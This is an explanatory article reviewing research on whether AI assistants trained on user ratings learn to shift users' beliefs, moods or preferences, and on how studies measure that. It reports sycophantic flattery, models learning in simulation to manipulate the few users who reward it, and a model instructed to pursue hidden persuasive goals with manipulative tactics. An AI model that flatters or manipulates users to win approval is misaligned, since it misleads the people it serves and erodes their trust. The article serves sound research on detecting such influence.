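# How to detect whether deployed AI assistants have learned to change their users' beliefs, moods or preferences

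## What has to be shown, and why it is hard

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are general-purpose chatbots that run on large language models, programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece. People bring them code and homework, and also quarrels, illnesses, money troubles and political questions. The companies that make these assistants train them partly on how people react to their replies. If replies that shift what a user believes, feels or wants also tended to earn better reactions, training would strengthen whatever produced the shift, even if nobody at the company intended it. Here, "learned influence" means influence that comes from behaviour which training strengthened because its effect on users raised the assistant's training score. It is hard to find out whether any assistant on the market has acquired it.

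### How an assistant learns from reactions

Training begins with pretraining, which adjusts a neural network to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. The resulting model can continue a document but makes a poor assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the later stages. The company first fine-tunes the model on examples of ideal replies written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, the company scores them, and an update makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score is called the reward, and it determines the direction in which the model's parameters move.

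Developers have traditionally based the reward on the judgments of paid annotators, who compare pairs of replies. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those judgments and then scores millions of replies. A user-feedback reward instead uses the reactions of users, such as thumbs-up ratings or continued use. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Meta built. People who chat with Meta AI can press on a reply to leave a heart. The team trained a classifier on a million examples, 100,000 of them with hearts, to estimate the chance that a reply would get one. That estimate was one of three rewards, alongside helpfulness and safety. OpenAI likewise added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the rewards behind its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. It withdrew the update within days because the model flattered people.

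User feedback comes from the same person the reply has just affected, and that person has already told the assistant a good deal about themselves before rating anything. An annotator, by contrast, usually judges an answer to someone else's question, and the model knows nothing about the annotator.

A man shouts at his sister for arriving late to their father's birthday. Half inclined to apologise, he asks an AI assistant whether he went too far. The assistant could ask what held her up and suggest that he call her, or it could tell him that anyone would have been angry and that he was setting a fair boundary. If the second reply convinces him that he was right, it seems perceptive to him and he taps thumbs-up. If it doesn't convince him, he might see it as flattery and give no rating. In this example, the reply gets a higher rating because it changed his mind. If the same thing happens with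 many users, training on their ratings makes the second kind of reply more common. This can happen without any plan to change users' minds, or any record of what they believed.

Experiments come fairly close to showing this. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives over eight turns of live chat. Half were randomly assigned a model that the researchers had made sycophantic, meaning it agreed with and validated users more than the facts warranted. Compared with the other half, these participants ended up about one point surer, on a seven-point scale, that they had been in the right, and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the quality of the replies higher, by about 9% according to the 2025 preprint.

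The same replies moved beliefs and earned better ratings, but this doesn't show that they earned the ratings by moving the beliefs. People enjoy agreement, and many would reward a flattering reply even if it left their opinion unchanged. In that case, training would be rewarding flattery, and the change in belief would be a side effect.

### The three links

The claim that a deployed assistant has learned to influence its users needs three things to be true:

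1. Users changed.
2. The assistant caused the change.
3. Training produced the behaviour that caused it, because that behaviour's effect on users raised the reward.

Surveys and platform records can establish the first link, but usually nothing beyond it. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, followed around 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. A small group showed more and more emotional cues in their conversations over time. The researchers could not tell whether the model's behaviour or events in those people's lives caused the change, and they also ran a randomized trial to address questions that the records could not answer. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem at Anthropic. In *Who's in Charge?*, they looked for conversations that could distort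 a user's beliefs or lead a user to hand over personal judgments and decisions. Among chats on which users had left feedback, the share of such conversations seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. New Claude models came out around then, but the mix of people who leave feedback may also have shifted, and the researchers do not attribute the rise to any particular model.

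Randomized trials can establish the second link, but by themselves they provide little evidence about the third, because measuring how a behaviour affects people does not show where the behaviour came from. Cheng's sycophantic model, for example, flattered people because researchers had set it up to do so.

To test the third link, researchers need access to the training process so they can compare checkpoints (saved copies of a model from different stages) or, better, models that differ only in their reward. Han and colleagues at Meta did the latter. They trained three versions with weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 on the heart reward and randomly assigned live users among them, with at least a million prompts per version. Hearts rose by 9.7% with the middle weight and by 28% with the highest. This is good evidence that a user-feedback reward can alter how a real product behaves. But the test did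 not measure what users believed or how they felt before and after, so it left the first two links untested. A test of the whole claim would have to combine the two designs by randomly assigning users to models that differ only in their reward and measuring the users themselves.

### Influence compares two histories

Influence, in the sense used here, is a change in a user's belief, mood or preference that would not have occurred without the assistant, or with a differently behaving one. The definition compares two possible histories of the same person. Let Y be the man's answer, a week after the party, to the question of how far he was in the right, on a scale from 1 to 7. Y(assistant A) is his answer in the history where he consulted assistant A. Y(assistant B) is his answer in the history where he consulted B, and a third history has him consulting nothing. The influence of A on him, relative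 to B, is the difference between the two answers. Averaged over a population, it becomes

E[Y(assistant A)] − E[Y(assistant B or none)]

where E stands for the mean over everyone in that population.

A before-and-after comparison can miss an assistant's influence. Suppose the man starts at 5 and would have cooled down to 3 within the week if left alone, but Assistant A keeps him at 5. His answers show no change, even though A has influenced him by two points.

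The result also depends on what the assistant is compared with. If the comparison is with having no assistant, the formula measures everything the assistant does, including teaching people things that are true, so influence in this sense can be good or bad. Comparing it with an assistant that behaves differently measures only the effect of that difference, which is usually the relevant effect when studying training. Researchers met this problem earlier with recommender systems, the programs that choose posts and videos for people. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes a baseline of how preferences would shift under a recommender that picks at random, as a stand-in for having no recommender. Chatbots have no obvious equivalent, since random replies would be gibberish, so researchers have to choose a baseline and justify it.

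The deeper difficulty is that each person lives through only one history. The man either consulted A or he didn't, and nobody can go back and collect the other answer. A natural substitute is to compare people who use A with people who use B, but that comparison mixes two quantities:

E[Y(A) | chose A] − E[Y(B) | chose B] = E[Y(A) − Y(B) | chose A] + (E[Y(B) | chose A] − E[Y(B) | chose B])

The bar means "among those who". The first term on the right is the influence of A on its own users. The term in brackets is the gap that would exist between the two groups even if everyone had used B. Statisticians call this confounding, which happens when a third factor, such as loneliness or a bereavement, affects both which assistant people use (or how much they use it) and the outcome being measured.

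Randomization makes the bracket zero, apart from chance. If a coin toss determines who gets A, the two groups resemble each other on average in loneliness, temper, politics and everything else, including traits that nobody thought to measure. The plain difference between the groups then estimates the influence. This holds only for what was assigned at random. If participants choose how many hours to spend with the assistant, comparisons between heavy and light users inside a trial are as exposed to confounding as they would be outside it.

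Randomization also measures only an average effect, which can hide a large effect on a few users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) found in experiments with simulated users that a model could learn to manipulate only the 2% who rewarded it for doing so. If 2% of real users moved by one point and nobody else moved, the average would shift by 0.02 points. Assuming answers had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a conventional trial would need close to 90,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that shift.

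### Other ways to get the same observations

Some explanations compete with the second link. The most obvious is selection, in which users choose, keep or use more heavily the assistant that already suits them. A man who is sure he was right about his sister may drop an assistant that doubts him and stay with one that agrees. The agreeable assistant then has a self-assured user, but it didn't make him self-assured. Another explanation is natural drift, the change a person would have gone through over the same period anyway. Quarrels cool, grief eases, and elections harden opinions. Since people often turn to an assistant when they feel worst, some of them would seem better a month later whatever it told them.

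In other explanations, the assistant did change people, but the third link does not hold. Incidental influence is a by-product of what the assistant says or how it was designed, and was never rewarded for its effect on users. Sycophancy may often start this way. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of open models at each stage of training and found that they had reached at least 92% of their later sycophancy scores before preference training began. Whether sycophancy appears as early as pretraining is disputed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that evidence of it in purely pretrained models failed to replicate on OpenAI's models. Personal information in the prompt can also increase sycophancy, without any further training. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin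 and colleagues, 2026), placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models.

A company may also deliberately make its assistant warm or engaging, either through its standing instructions or by training for it directly. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that warmth training raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11 points when the user had stated a belief. If such an assistant changes its users, the cause is a design decision that the company could reverse.

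Showing that reinforcement learning made a model more agreeable would not show that the model learned this from users' reactions. Many rewards now come from another AI model that grades replies against a written rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model without any user ratings, using rubrics that stressed values such as supportiveness, chosen because they seemed likely to favour sycophancy. Its rate of inappropriate agreement was about 3 points higher than under rubrics that played those values down.

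### Why researchers expect different answers

The case for expecting deployed systems to learn to influence users starts with how they are trained. Williams and colleagues argue that training a system to maximize a signal gives the system an incentive to influence the source of that signal by any available means, and here the source is a person whose beliefs and moods can be changed. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that preference-based training increases sycophancy under a modest condition, namely that sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the high-reward replies the model already produces. There are signs that real ratings lean this way, since Sharma and colleagues found above-average thumbs-up rates for conversations they had flagged as potentially distorting.

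Sceptics reply that the signal and the optimization are both too weak. Only about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages received a heart. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tried to learn from users' reactions in ordinary chat logs and found gains on short questions but none on longer, harder ones. In three datasets of human preferences, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that people favoured the more validating reply by only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, often where agreement was appropriate. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons by Yang and colleagues. Developers also mix user feedback with other rewards, limit how far a model may move from its starting point, and mostly optimize over short stretches of conversation. According to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), short stretches can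 leave too little time for the reward gained from influence to outweigh the reward given up for it, although some forms of influence increase reward within a single step.

The sparseness argument looks like the weakest of these. One heart per thousand messages still gave Meta 100,000 positive examples, enough for the 28% rise. But the model learned rather crude habits from them, which fall far short of changing minds. Its tone grew more cheerful, and the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, because people tend to leave hearts at the end of a chat. The evidence from open models also has a gap, because those models were trained on published preference datasets and never on the reactions of their own users. Both camps are guessing how much more a changed user rewards an assistant than a merely flattered one does, and how hard a given company trains on the difference. Neither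 can be derived from theory, and both could differ between products.

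## Measuring beliefs, moods and preferences before and after use

Researchers measure influence by comparing two values of a user's belief, mood or preference, so they have to decide what to ask, when to ask it and how to turn the answers into numbers. These choices can change the result. In several experiments, one measure showed an effect and another showed none in the same people.

### Beliefs

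The usual tool is an agreement scale from 0 to 100. A user reads a statement, such as "I was in the right", rates how strongly he agrees, talks to the assistant, and then rates the statement again. The scale detects small changes that a yes-or-no question would miss.

The same before-and-after ratings can give different results depending on how they are scored. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had 304 people rate factual claims and opinions on a slider, read an AI response, and rate them again. Participants couldn't leave the slider at 50, so they had to take a side. The researchers recorded a belief switch when someone crossed 50, and measured belief shift as how far the rating moved towards or away from the AI's position. Highly confident responses increased the shift but produced fewer switches than moderately confident ones. Counting only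 switches would therefore miss much of the effect of a confident tone. A surprising number of ratings also moved away from the AI's position, often because the person had misread which side it was on, so it is worth asking participants what they think the assistant argued.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) groups people by their starting score. If the assistant argues for a policy, a user who moves from 60 to 90 counts as strengthened, while a user who starts at 30 counts as flipped once they pass 50. Each person is eligible for only one of these outcomes, and people who start at exactly 50 go into the strengthening group.

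The distinction matters for sycophancy, because an assistant that agrees with everyone doesn't push anyone to the opposite view. The people in Cheng's experiment who grew surer that they had been in the right had mostly strengthened a belief they already held, so a test that counted only flips would have found little. Both outcomes are all-or-nothing, though. A move from 51 to 49 counts as a flip, but a drop from 95 to 55 doesn't. Researchers who report flips should also report how far beliefs moved on average.

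### Moods

A mood can change within minutes, so researchers ask people to rate theirs every day or around each session. People rate how pleasant they feel and how aroused, meaning how keyed up or calm. Anger and sadness are both unpleasant, so a pleasantness rating alone might not show that an assistant had turned a user from angry to sad, even though that is a large change in mood.

Loneliness and dependence build up over weeks, and for these researchers use longer questionnaires. The OpenAI–MIT trial used four:

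- The ULS-8 is an eight-item version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale. People report how often statements such as "I lack companionship" apply to them.
- The LSNS-6, or Lubben Social Network Scale, measures socialization with six questions. People count the relatives and friends they hear from at least once a month, can confide in, or could call on for help. A high score is good here, unlike on the other three.
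- The ADS-9, or Affective Dependence Scale, has nine items. Psychologists developed it for emotional dependence on another person, and chatbot researchers apply it to the assistant.
- The PCUS, or Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, covers signs familiar from research on addiction, such as preoccupation and loss of control.

Fast measures, such as daily mood ratings, can show improvement while slow ones, such as social network scores, show decline. Suppose a man shouts at his sister, and the assistant tells him that anyone would have been angry. He feels better that evening, and his daily mood rating rises. If he then doesn't call her for two months, his social network score falls. A reward based on a thumbs-up he gave on the evening of the chat would reflect the improvement but not the later loss. Anyone looking for learned influence therefore needs slow measures, even though fast ones are more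 sensitive.

The dependence and problematic-use scales make little sense for people who have never used an assistant, so there is often no true "before" score, and a control group without an assistant cannot serve as a comparison. Researchers can instead compare one assistant with another, or early use with later use. Problematic use also overlaps with heavy use almost by definition, so a correlation between PCUS scores and hours of chat is less informative than it sounds.

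### Preferences

Stated preferences are easy to collect, but they don't require the user to give anything up, as real choices do. A user who says he now supports a charity has committed himself to nothing, and he may only be agreeing with the last thing he read.

Akbulut and colleagues collected both kinds. After a conversation about public policy, participants could say they would sign a petition, then donate part of a promised bonus ($3 in the United States) to an organisation campaigning for their side. After a conversation about investing, they could ask to speak to a financial adviser, then stake extra bonus money on the portfolio they had just chosen. In the health version, they chose between two food supplements, could ask to consult a health adviser, and could trade bonus money for a trial pack. Participants learned afterwards that the organisations, funds and supplements were invented,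 but when they chose, they believed they were spending money.

The sums were small and came from the researchers, so these choices are only somewhat closer to real life than ratings. Real choices are also hard to measure both before and after use, because a person who has just donated may not want to donate again. Akbulut and colleagues therefore offered the choices only at the end and relied on random assignment to make the groups comparable.

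### Why the difference between two scores misleads

With any of these instruments, the difference between the scores before and after use reflects the assistant's influence and several other factors.

Users' beliefs, moods and preferences can drift between the two measurements for reasons unrelated to the assistant. A comparison group that answers on the same dates drifts by the same amount on average, so researchers can subtract its change from the users' change.

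Regression to the mean is less intuitive and does more damage. Suppose that users answer a loneliness questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, that the average is 50, and that the reliability is 0.8. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people. The remaining fifth is noise, such as a bad night or a misread question. A researcher picks out the users who scored 80 and tests them again a month later. Nothing has influenced them in the meantime. Their expected score is

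mean + reliability × (first score − mean) = 50 + 0.8 × (80 − 50) = 74

This happens because people score 80 partly from being lonely and partly from having a bad day. If true levels and noise both follow a bell curve, the average true level among people who scored 80 is 74, and the other six points are noise. At the second test, noise is as likely to lower their scores as raise them, so on average the six points disappear.

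Suppose the assistant made each of these users three points lonelier. They would average 77 at the second test, so the before-and-after difference would show a three-point improvement. The estimate would have the wrong sign, and a larger sample would not correct it. Averaging two baseline tests helps because the average is more reliable (about 0.89) than either test alone. People who averaged 80 would then be expected to score 76.7 without any effect from the assistant. A comparison group chosen by the same rule is better still, because it falls by the same six points.

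A single mood rating is much noisier than a questionnaire, so regression to the mean distorts it more. If ratings average 50 and each correlates at only 0.4 with the next, a user who opens the assistant on a bad evening and rates his mood at 20 should rate it at 38 the next time he is asked, even if the chat had no effect. That 18-point rise could be mistaken for evidence that the assistant comforted him.

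Participants may also guess what result the researcher hopes to see, for example when they rate a claim, spend five minutes with a chatbot that argues against it, and then rate the same claim again. Some will change their answers to fit the guess and others will resist, which psychologists call demand effects. A control group removes these effects only if its members have reason to make the same guess. The control group in the Google DeepMind study is a reasonable match because it read cards that also argued for one side. A control group that chats about holidays would have no reason to make that guess. Waiting two weeks before the second rating helps a little, and so does asking participants for money.

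Finally, some people never give a second score, and their absence can bias the average. If 1,000 people use an assistant for a month, and 500 end up ten points happier and 500 ten points less happy, the average change is zero. But if 200 of the less happy group skip the final survey, the remaining 800 show an average gain of 2.5 points. Randomization doesn't prevent this. If a cold assistant drives away different people than a warm one does, groups that were similar at the start of a trial will no longer be similar at the end.

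### Moral judgments after two weeks

An experiment at the University of Hong Kong had most of these problems. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate eight misdeeds, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, the participant talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the same misdeed again. In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the misdeed and tried to change the rating without saying so. It argued for leniency if the person had started above 5 and for strictness if the person had started below 5. In the other four rounds, the control condition, it made small talk about topics such as cats and dogs. After 14 to 16 days, 47 of the participants rated all eight misdeeds again.

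Among those 47, ratings that the chatbot tried to lower fell from an average of 7.48 to 6.98 straight after the chat and 6.81 at follow-up. Only 26 people had both follow-up data and a rating low enough for the chatbot to argue for strictness. Their average rating rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then 4.67. Average ratings in the control rounds moved little, from 5.58 to 5.55 and then 5.38. Teng and colleagues conclude that the effect persisted and grew.

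The conclusion about the first five minutes holds up better than the one about the two weeks. The chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, the same directions regression to the mean would have moved them. The control group's average can't rule out regression, because falls among high ratings and rises among low ones cancel out. In their supplement, Teng and colleagues therefore split the control ratings into those that started above 5 and those that started below. Neither group changed significantly between the first and second ratings, while the ratings the chatbot tried to change did, so regression doesn't explain the immediate effect.

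By the follow-up, however, control ratings that had started above 5 had fallen significantly without any persuasion, while the ratings that the chatbot had argued down stayed roughly the same. Teng and colleagues take this stability as evidence that the effect persisted, but the gap between persuaded and unpersuaded ratings narrowed over the two weeks, which undercuts the claim that the effect grew. The supplement compares the second rating with the follow-up. A fair test of persistence would compare the change from the first rating to the follow-up in both groups.

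Another weakness of the control condition is that it used small talk. A balanced discussion of the same misdeed would be a more interesting comparison, because it might also have pulled extreme ratings towards the middle. Small talk also gives participants no hint that their rating should change. Teng and colleagues argue that people were unaware of the persuasion because they rated both chatbots about equally likable and convincing. That is weak evidence, since people can notice that someone is trying to persuade them and still like that person.

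The six people who never replied had given almost the same first ratings as the rest (6.02 against 6.06). This is mildly reassuring, but dropout distorts results when it depends on how people changed, and we can't tell from first ratings whether that happened.

The experiment also shows that an effect can be narrow. Participants rated how severely each wrongdoer should be punished, and the chatbot had a modest overall effect on those ratings straight after the chat and no detectable effect two weeks later. People who call an act less immoral but would punish it just as severely have changed their minds only in a rather limited sense.

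### What a model attempts and what it achieves

Akbulut and colleagues studied far more people and used a better comparison. They ran nine experiments on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. About a third of participants talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was instructed to pursue a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, using specified manipulative tactics. Another third talked to the same model with the same kind of goal, but it was told not to deceive and was not told to manipulate. The rest read the one-sided cards.

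The researchers distinguished propensity from efficacy. Propensity is how often the model uses manipulative tactics, which they measured as the share of its replies that contained at least one of eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. Efficacy is how often people changed, compared with people who read the cards.

In the policy experiments, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative tactic when the model had instructions to manipulate, and 8.8% when it did not. These rates are approximate because another AI model counted the tactics. Its accuracy was 94.8% on clear examples and 57.3% on a set with many borderline cases.

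The version of the model that used three times as many manipulative tactics mostly didn't change more people than the other version, although it should have if those tactics were what changed people. The table gives the statistically significant differences that Akbulut and colleagues found, where "both" means that both versions of the model had a larger effect than the cards.

| | Strengthened belief | Flipped belief | Stated commitment | Money |
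|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both | Both | Both | None |
| Finance | Both, more with manipulation | Both | None | Both |
| Health | Fewer than the cards without manipulation | More with manipulation | None | None |

Instructing the model to manipulate people made a detectable difference in health and, for strengthened beliefs, in finance, but not on any measure in public policy. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change, and maligning a group was associated with more. The tactics were not assigned at random, so the model may have appealed to fear more often with people who were already resisting it.

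A company could scan its transcripts for manipulative phrases cheaply and without a survey. But such a scan would have rated one version of Gemini more than three times as bad as the other, even though their effects on policy opinions were indistinguishable. It could also miss learned influence, because the rewarded behaviour may not be one of the eight tactics it looks for. A scan can detect a change in behaviour between two models, but the company would have to measure users to learn whether that change affected them.

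Results also differed between stated choices and choices that involved money. After talking to the model about policy, people were more willing to sign a petition than those who had read the cards, but no more willing to donate. After talking to it about finance, people staked more money but were no more willing to see an adviser. If a study had used only one of these measures, its conclusion would have depended on which one.

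The comparison group also affects the results. The model did worst on health, but the cards did best there, perhaps because the researchers had presented them as reviews from a focus group. Results for participants in India also differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. Both versions of Gemini had a hidden goal, which an ordinary assistant presumably lacks. The 8.8% therefore describes a model instructed to persuade, and the figure for a product in normal use could be much lower.

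### Feeling persuaded and being persuaded

It would be much simpler to ask users whether an assistant had changed their minds. Unfortunately their impressions are a poor guide.

In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026; first released in 2025), 1,000 people in the United Kingdom discussed one of five debatable topics, such as space exploration or taxes on the rich, with a version of GPT-5. The researchers randomly assigned the model a side. Participants gave their opinions on four statements before and after a three- to five-minute chat, and rated how persuasive the model had been.

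Participants rated the model as more persuasive when it agreed with them, perhaps because they already accepted its argument. Their prior support for the topic had a correlation of 0.27 with rated persuasiveness when the model argued in favour, and −0.25 when it argued against. But their measured opinions moved further towards the model's position when it disagreed with them.

Part of this pattern may be regression to the mean. People with strong opinions tend to answer nearer the middle the second time, which counts as movement towards a model that disagrees with them and away from one that agrees. Eder and colleagues had no group that answered twice without talking to a model, so they could not measure this effect. Regression would not explain the average shift towards the model's side, about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. The study assigned the model's side at random, so movement towards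 the middle was about as likely to count against the model as for it.

Users presumably give a thumbs-up to replies that seem persuasive, warm and competent. If so, a reward built from ratings favours agreement, and the disagreeing model would earn less reward even though it changed more minds. Training on ratings therefore looks more likely to strengthen users' existing beliefs than to reverse them, which is another reason to score the two effects separately.

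### When a changed belief is a better one

A large score on any of these scales does not prove harm, because influence can benefit a user, as when he learns that two of his medicines interact. A company could reasonably object to an audit that treated every change as harmful.

Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation by its process, as influence that circumvents a person's ability to reason, and regard it as wrong even when it fails. However, their efficacy scores don't separate people who changed because of a manipulative tactic from people who changed because of a good argument, so they call the measure "persuasive" efficacy.

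*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes a different standard, the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed. A random sample of citizens answers questions about policy, reads balanced briefings, debates in small groups, questions competing experts, and then answers the same questions again. People who disagree about what the public should believe might still agree that this is a reasonable way for opinions to change. If conversations with an assistant shift opinions in the same direction as a deliberative poll does, that is some evidence that the assistant's influence is benign.

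One study used 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on taxes and benefits, energy, voting rules and chatbot behaviour. The researchers randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three quarters of the participants discussed a set of the proposals with their model, and the rest talked to it about travel. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade.

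Individual answers in the discussion group changed by an average of 0.94 points on a 0–10 scale for the political questions and 1.30 for those about chatbots. These figures ignore direction, so noise inflates them. An accidental move from 6 to 7 and one from 7 to 6 both count as a one-point change. The average shift on each proposal is more useful. Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain it after conversations with a model, and the association was statistically significant for both sets of questions. Conversations about travel showed no such association.

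The models also had very similar effects on opinion, even though participants judged them differently. They rated GPT-5, for instance, significantly lower than the others on most qualities, such as how compelling and enjoyable it was. Here too, users' impressions did not predict measured change.

Conversations with a model differed from deliberation in their effect on the spread of opinion. The standard deviation fell by 0.13 points in the polls, but after conversations with a model it rose by 0.11 on the political questions and 0.10 on those about chatbots. The increase was significant on its own but not clearly larger than in the travel group (p = 0.07). The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls and did not narrow after the chats. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that sycophancy may be the reason, since a model that tells each side what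 it wants to hear would leave them further apart than discussion with opponents would.

Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that a match with the poll doesn't show that the assistant gave people good reasons, since two processes can move average opinion the same way by different means. Nor does a mismatch prove manipulation, because the assistant may have drawn on information that the poll's briefings left out. Polls also become outdated, which is partly why the researchers dropped immigration. They advise against training models to match the polls.

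An assistant could also follow the polls on all 65 proposals and still mislead a small group of users, like the 2% in the simulations by Williams and colleagues. And deliberative polls exist only for public questions. Researchers have no comparable standard for a good change of mind on personal questions, such as whether a man should apologise to his sister, and Cheng's experiment found that flattery changed people's minds on questions of this kind.

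## Following heavy users in platform records and surveys

Most of the experiments described so far recruited people for a few minutes. The company that runs an assistant has records of what people wrote or said to it over months of ordinary use. These records include the heaviest users, whom recruited samples mostly miss. To study the records, researchers choose a group of users to follow, called a cohort, and have a language model label each conversation for signs of, say, loneliness or dependence. They link the labels to user accounts and fit a trend to each user's history to see whether the user is changing. They can also survey some of the same people, because a transcript contains only what someone chose to tell the assistant.

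Phang and colleagues did all of this with ChatGPT in late 2024, shortly after OpenAI released Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people have spoken conversations with the assistant. They chose voice because they expected it to encourage affective use, meaning use for emotional purposes such as support or company.

### Choosing whom to follow

The researchers built a cohort of heavy users by adding, each day, the 1,000 people who had sent the most messages in Advanced Voice Mode that day. Anyone added once stayed in the cohort until the study ended. A random sample of Advanced Voice Mode users served as a comparison group. The researchers analysed only English conversations, so they kept only the heavy users who held more than 80% of their conversations in English. That left about 6,000 people, whom they followed over three months.

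This rule starts each history at an unusual moment. A woman who normally talks to ChatGPT for ten minutes a day might talk to it for hours in the week her marriage ends, which puts her in the top 1,000 and so in the cohort. Over the next month she recovers and her conversations become less emotional, so her trend slopes downwards even if ChatGPT did nothing for her or slowed her recovery. This is regression to the mean again, and it makes a cohort look healthier over time than it is.

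Phang and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may bias their results, since it selects people only after they have become heavy users. It therefore misses the weeks in which their use grew, which may be when an assistant influences people most. A better cohort would enrol people when they first open the product and follow all of them. Most would be light users, though, so the company would have to label far more conversations to learn about the same number of heavy users.

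### Labelling the conversations

The labels came from EmoClassifiersV1, a set of 25 questions that a language model answers with yes, no or unsure. Five cover loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-doubt and possible dependence in the conversation as a whole. Of the 20 narrower questions, 12 are about the user's messages, such as whether the user is seeking comfort or says they would rather talk to the chatbot than to people. Six are about the assistant's messages, such as whether it calls the user "honey" or claims to be sentient. The last two are about exchanges between them, such as whether the assistant accepts a title like "girlfriend".

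To save computing, the system checks a narrow question only if the answer to a related broad one was yes, and otherwise records a no. OpenAI ran about 36 million classifications on more than 3 million conversations in this way. Nobody read the conversations, and only the labels were stored. The shortcut misses some behaviour. For example, if ChatGPT calls a user "honey" while helping with a spreadsheet and the rest of the conversation is unemotional, the system doesn't check for pet names.

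Long conversations are also more likely to be labeled than short ones, even when nothing else differs. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages, and a single flag is enough to label the whole conversation. The chance of a false label is then about 10% for a conversation of 10 messages and 63% for one of 100. Heavy users tend to have longer conversations, so they would look more emotional even if their messages were no different from other users'.

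Phang and colleagues propose a correction. Instead of asking whether any message in a conversation got a yes, it asks how likely a random sample of K messages would be to include one that did. If the conversation has N messages and m of them got a yes, then

score = 1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

where C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K messages from N. With K set at 10, a single yes in a conversation of 100 messages counts as 0.1 instead of 1. The researchers tried this on conversations from their 28-day trial. The overall pattern stayed the same, but the scores of the heaviest users came down relative to everyone else's. In the platform records, the classifier read each conversation as a whole, so the arithmetic is different there, but a long conversation still offers more opportunities for a yes.

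Another problem is that some of the labels describe ChatGPT rather than its user. Heavy users had higher rates than the comparison group on every label, and Phang and colleagues single out three with rates more than twice as high: the assistant using pet names, expressing a desire, and making demands on the user. Heavy users may have asked for this behaviour, or long emotional conversations may draw it out of the model, but neither would show that the users' feelings have changed.

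This matters most for trends. If OpenAI had made the voice warmer halfway through the study, the assistant labels would have risen for everyone, and thousands of people would have seemed to grow attached at once. It therefore makes sense to use assistant labels to measure what users were exposed to, and to look for a response only in the labels on users' own messages.

### A small group with most of the emotion

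Among the 6,000 heavy users, emotional conversations were concentrated in a few people. On most labels, most users had almost no conversations marked yes, often fewer than 1%. Yes answers were regular only among the tenth of users with the highest rate on a given label, and a small number of these users had them in more than half of their conversations. An average over all 6,000 would have hidden these users almost completely.

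To see who was changing, the researchers calculated the daily share of each user's conversations that had a given label, then summarized the trend by the slope of a straight line fitted to those shares. They included only people who had used the product on at least 14 days, roughly the more active half of the cohort. Most slopes were flat or falling, but a small minority of users had rising ones.

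The researchers decline to attribute that tail to the model, because the records contained nothing about events in users' lives. OpenAI doesn't routinely collect basic facts such as a user's gender or previous experience with AI. Phang and colleagues also say it is hard to distinguish a model that pushes users towards affective use from one that responds to what they already wanted. Labelling more months of conversations would not settle this, because the transcripts don't contain the missing information.

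Some of the tail may also be noise. If users have three conversations a day, each with a constant 20% chance of getting a particular label, about one user in six would have a fitted line that rises by 20 percentage points or more over 14 days by chance. Shuffling the order of each user's days and refitting the lines would show how big a tail to expect if nobody were changing. Phang and colleagues don't report such a check, so it is unclear how many of the rising lines reflect real change.

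The survey was meant to show how users saw their relationship with ChatGPT. In mid-November 2024, 4,076 people (1,743 heavy users and 2,333 from the comparison group) answered 11 multiple-choice questions in a pop-up on the ChatGPT website. Ten questions asked how far they agreed with statements such as "I consider ChatGPT to be a friend". The last asked whether using ChatGPT had changed their desire to interact with other people. The two groups gave broadly similar answers. Heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to expect distress if its voice or personality changed, but only a minority of each group called it a friend.

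People chose whether to answer, which could easily distort these figures. If 10% of heavy users regarded ChatGPT as a friend and they were twice as likely as other heavy users to respond to the pop-up, the survey result would be 18%. Voice mode had launched on phones, but the pop-up appeared only on the website, so people who used only the phone app never saw it. The survey also ran only once, so it could not show whether anyone's view had changed.

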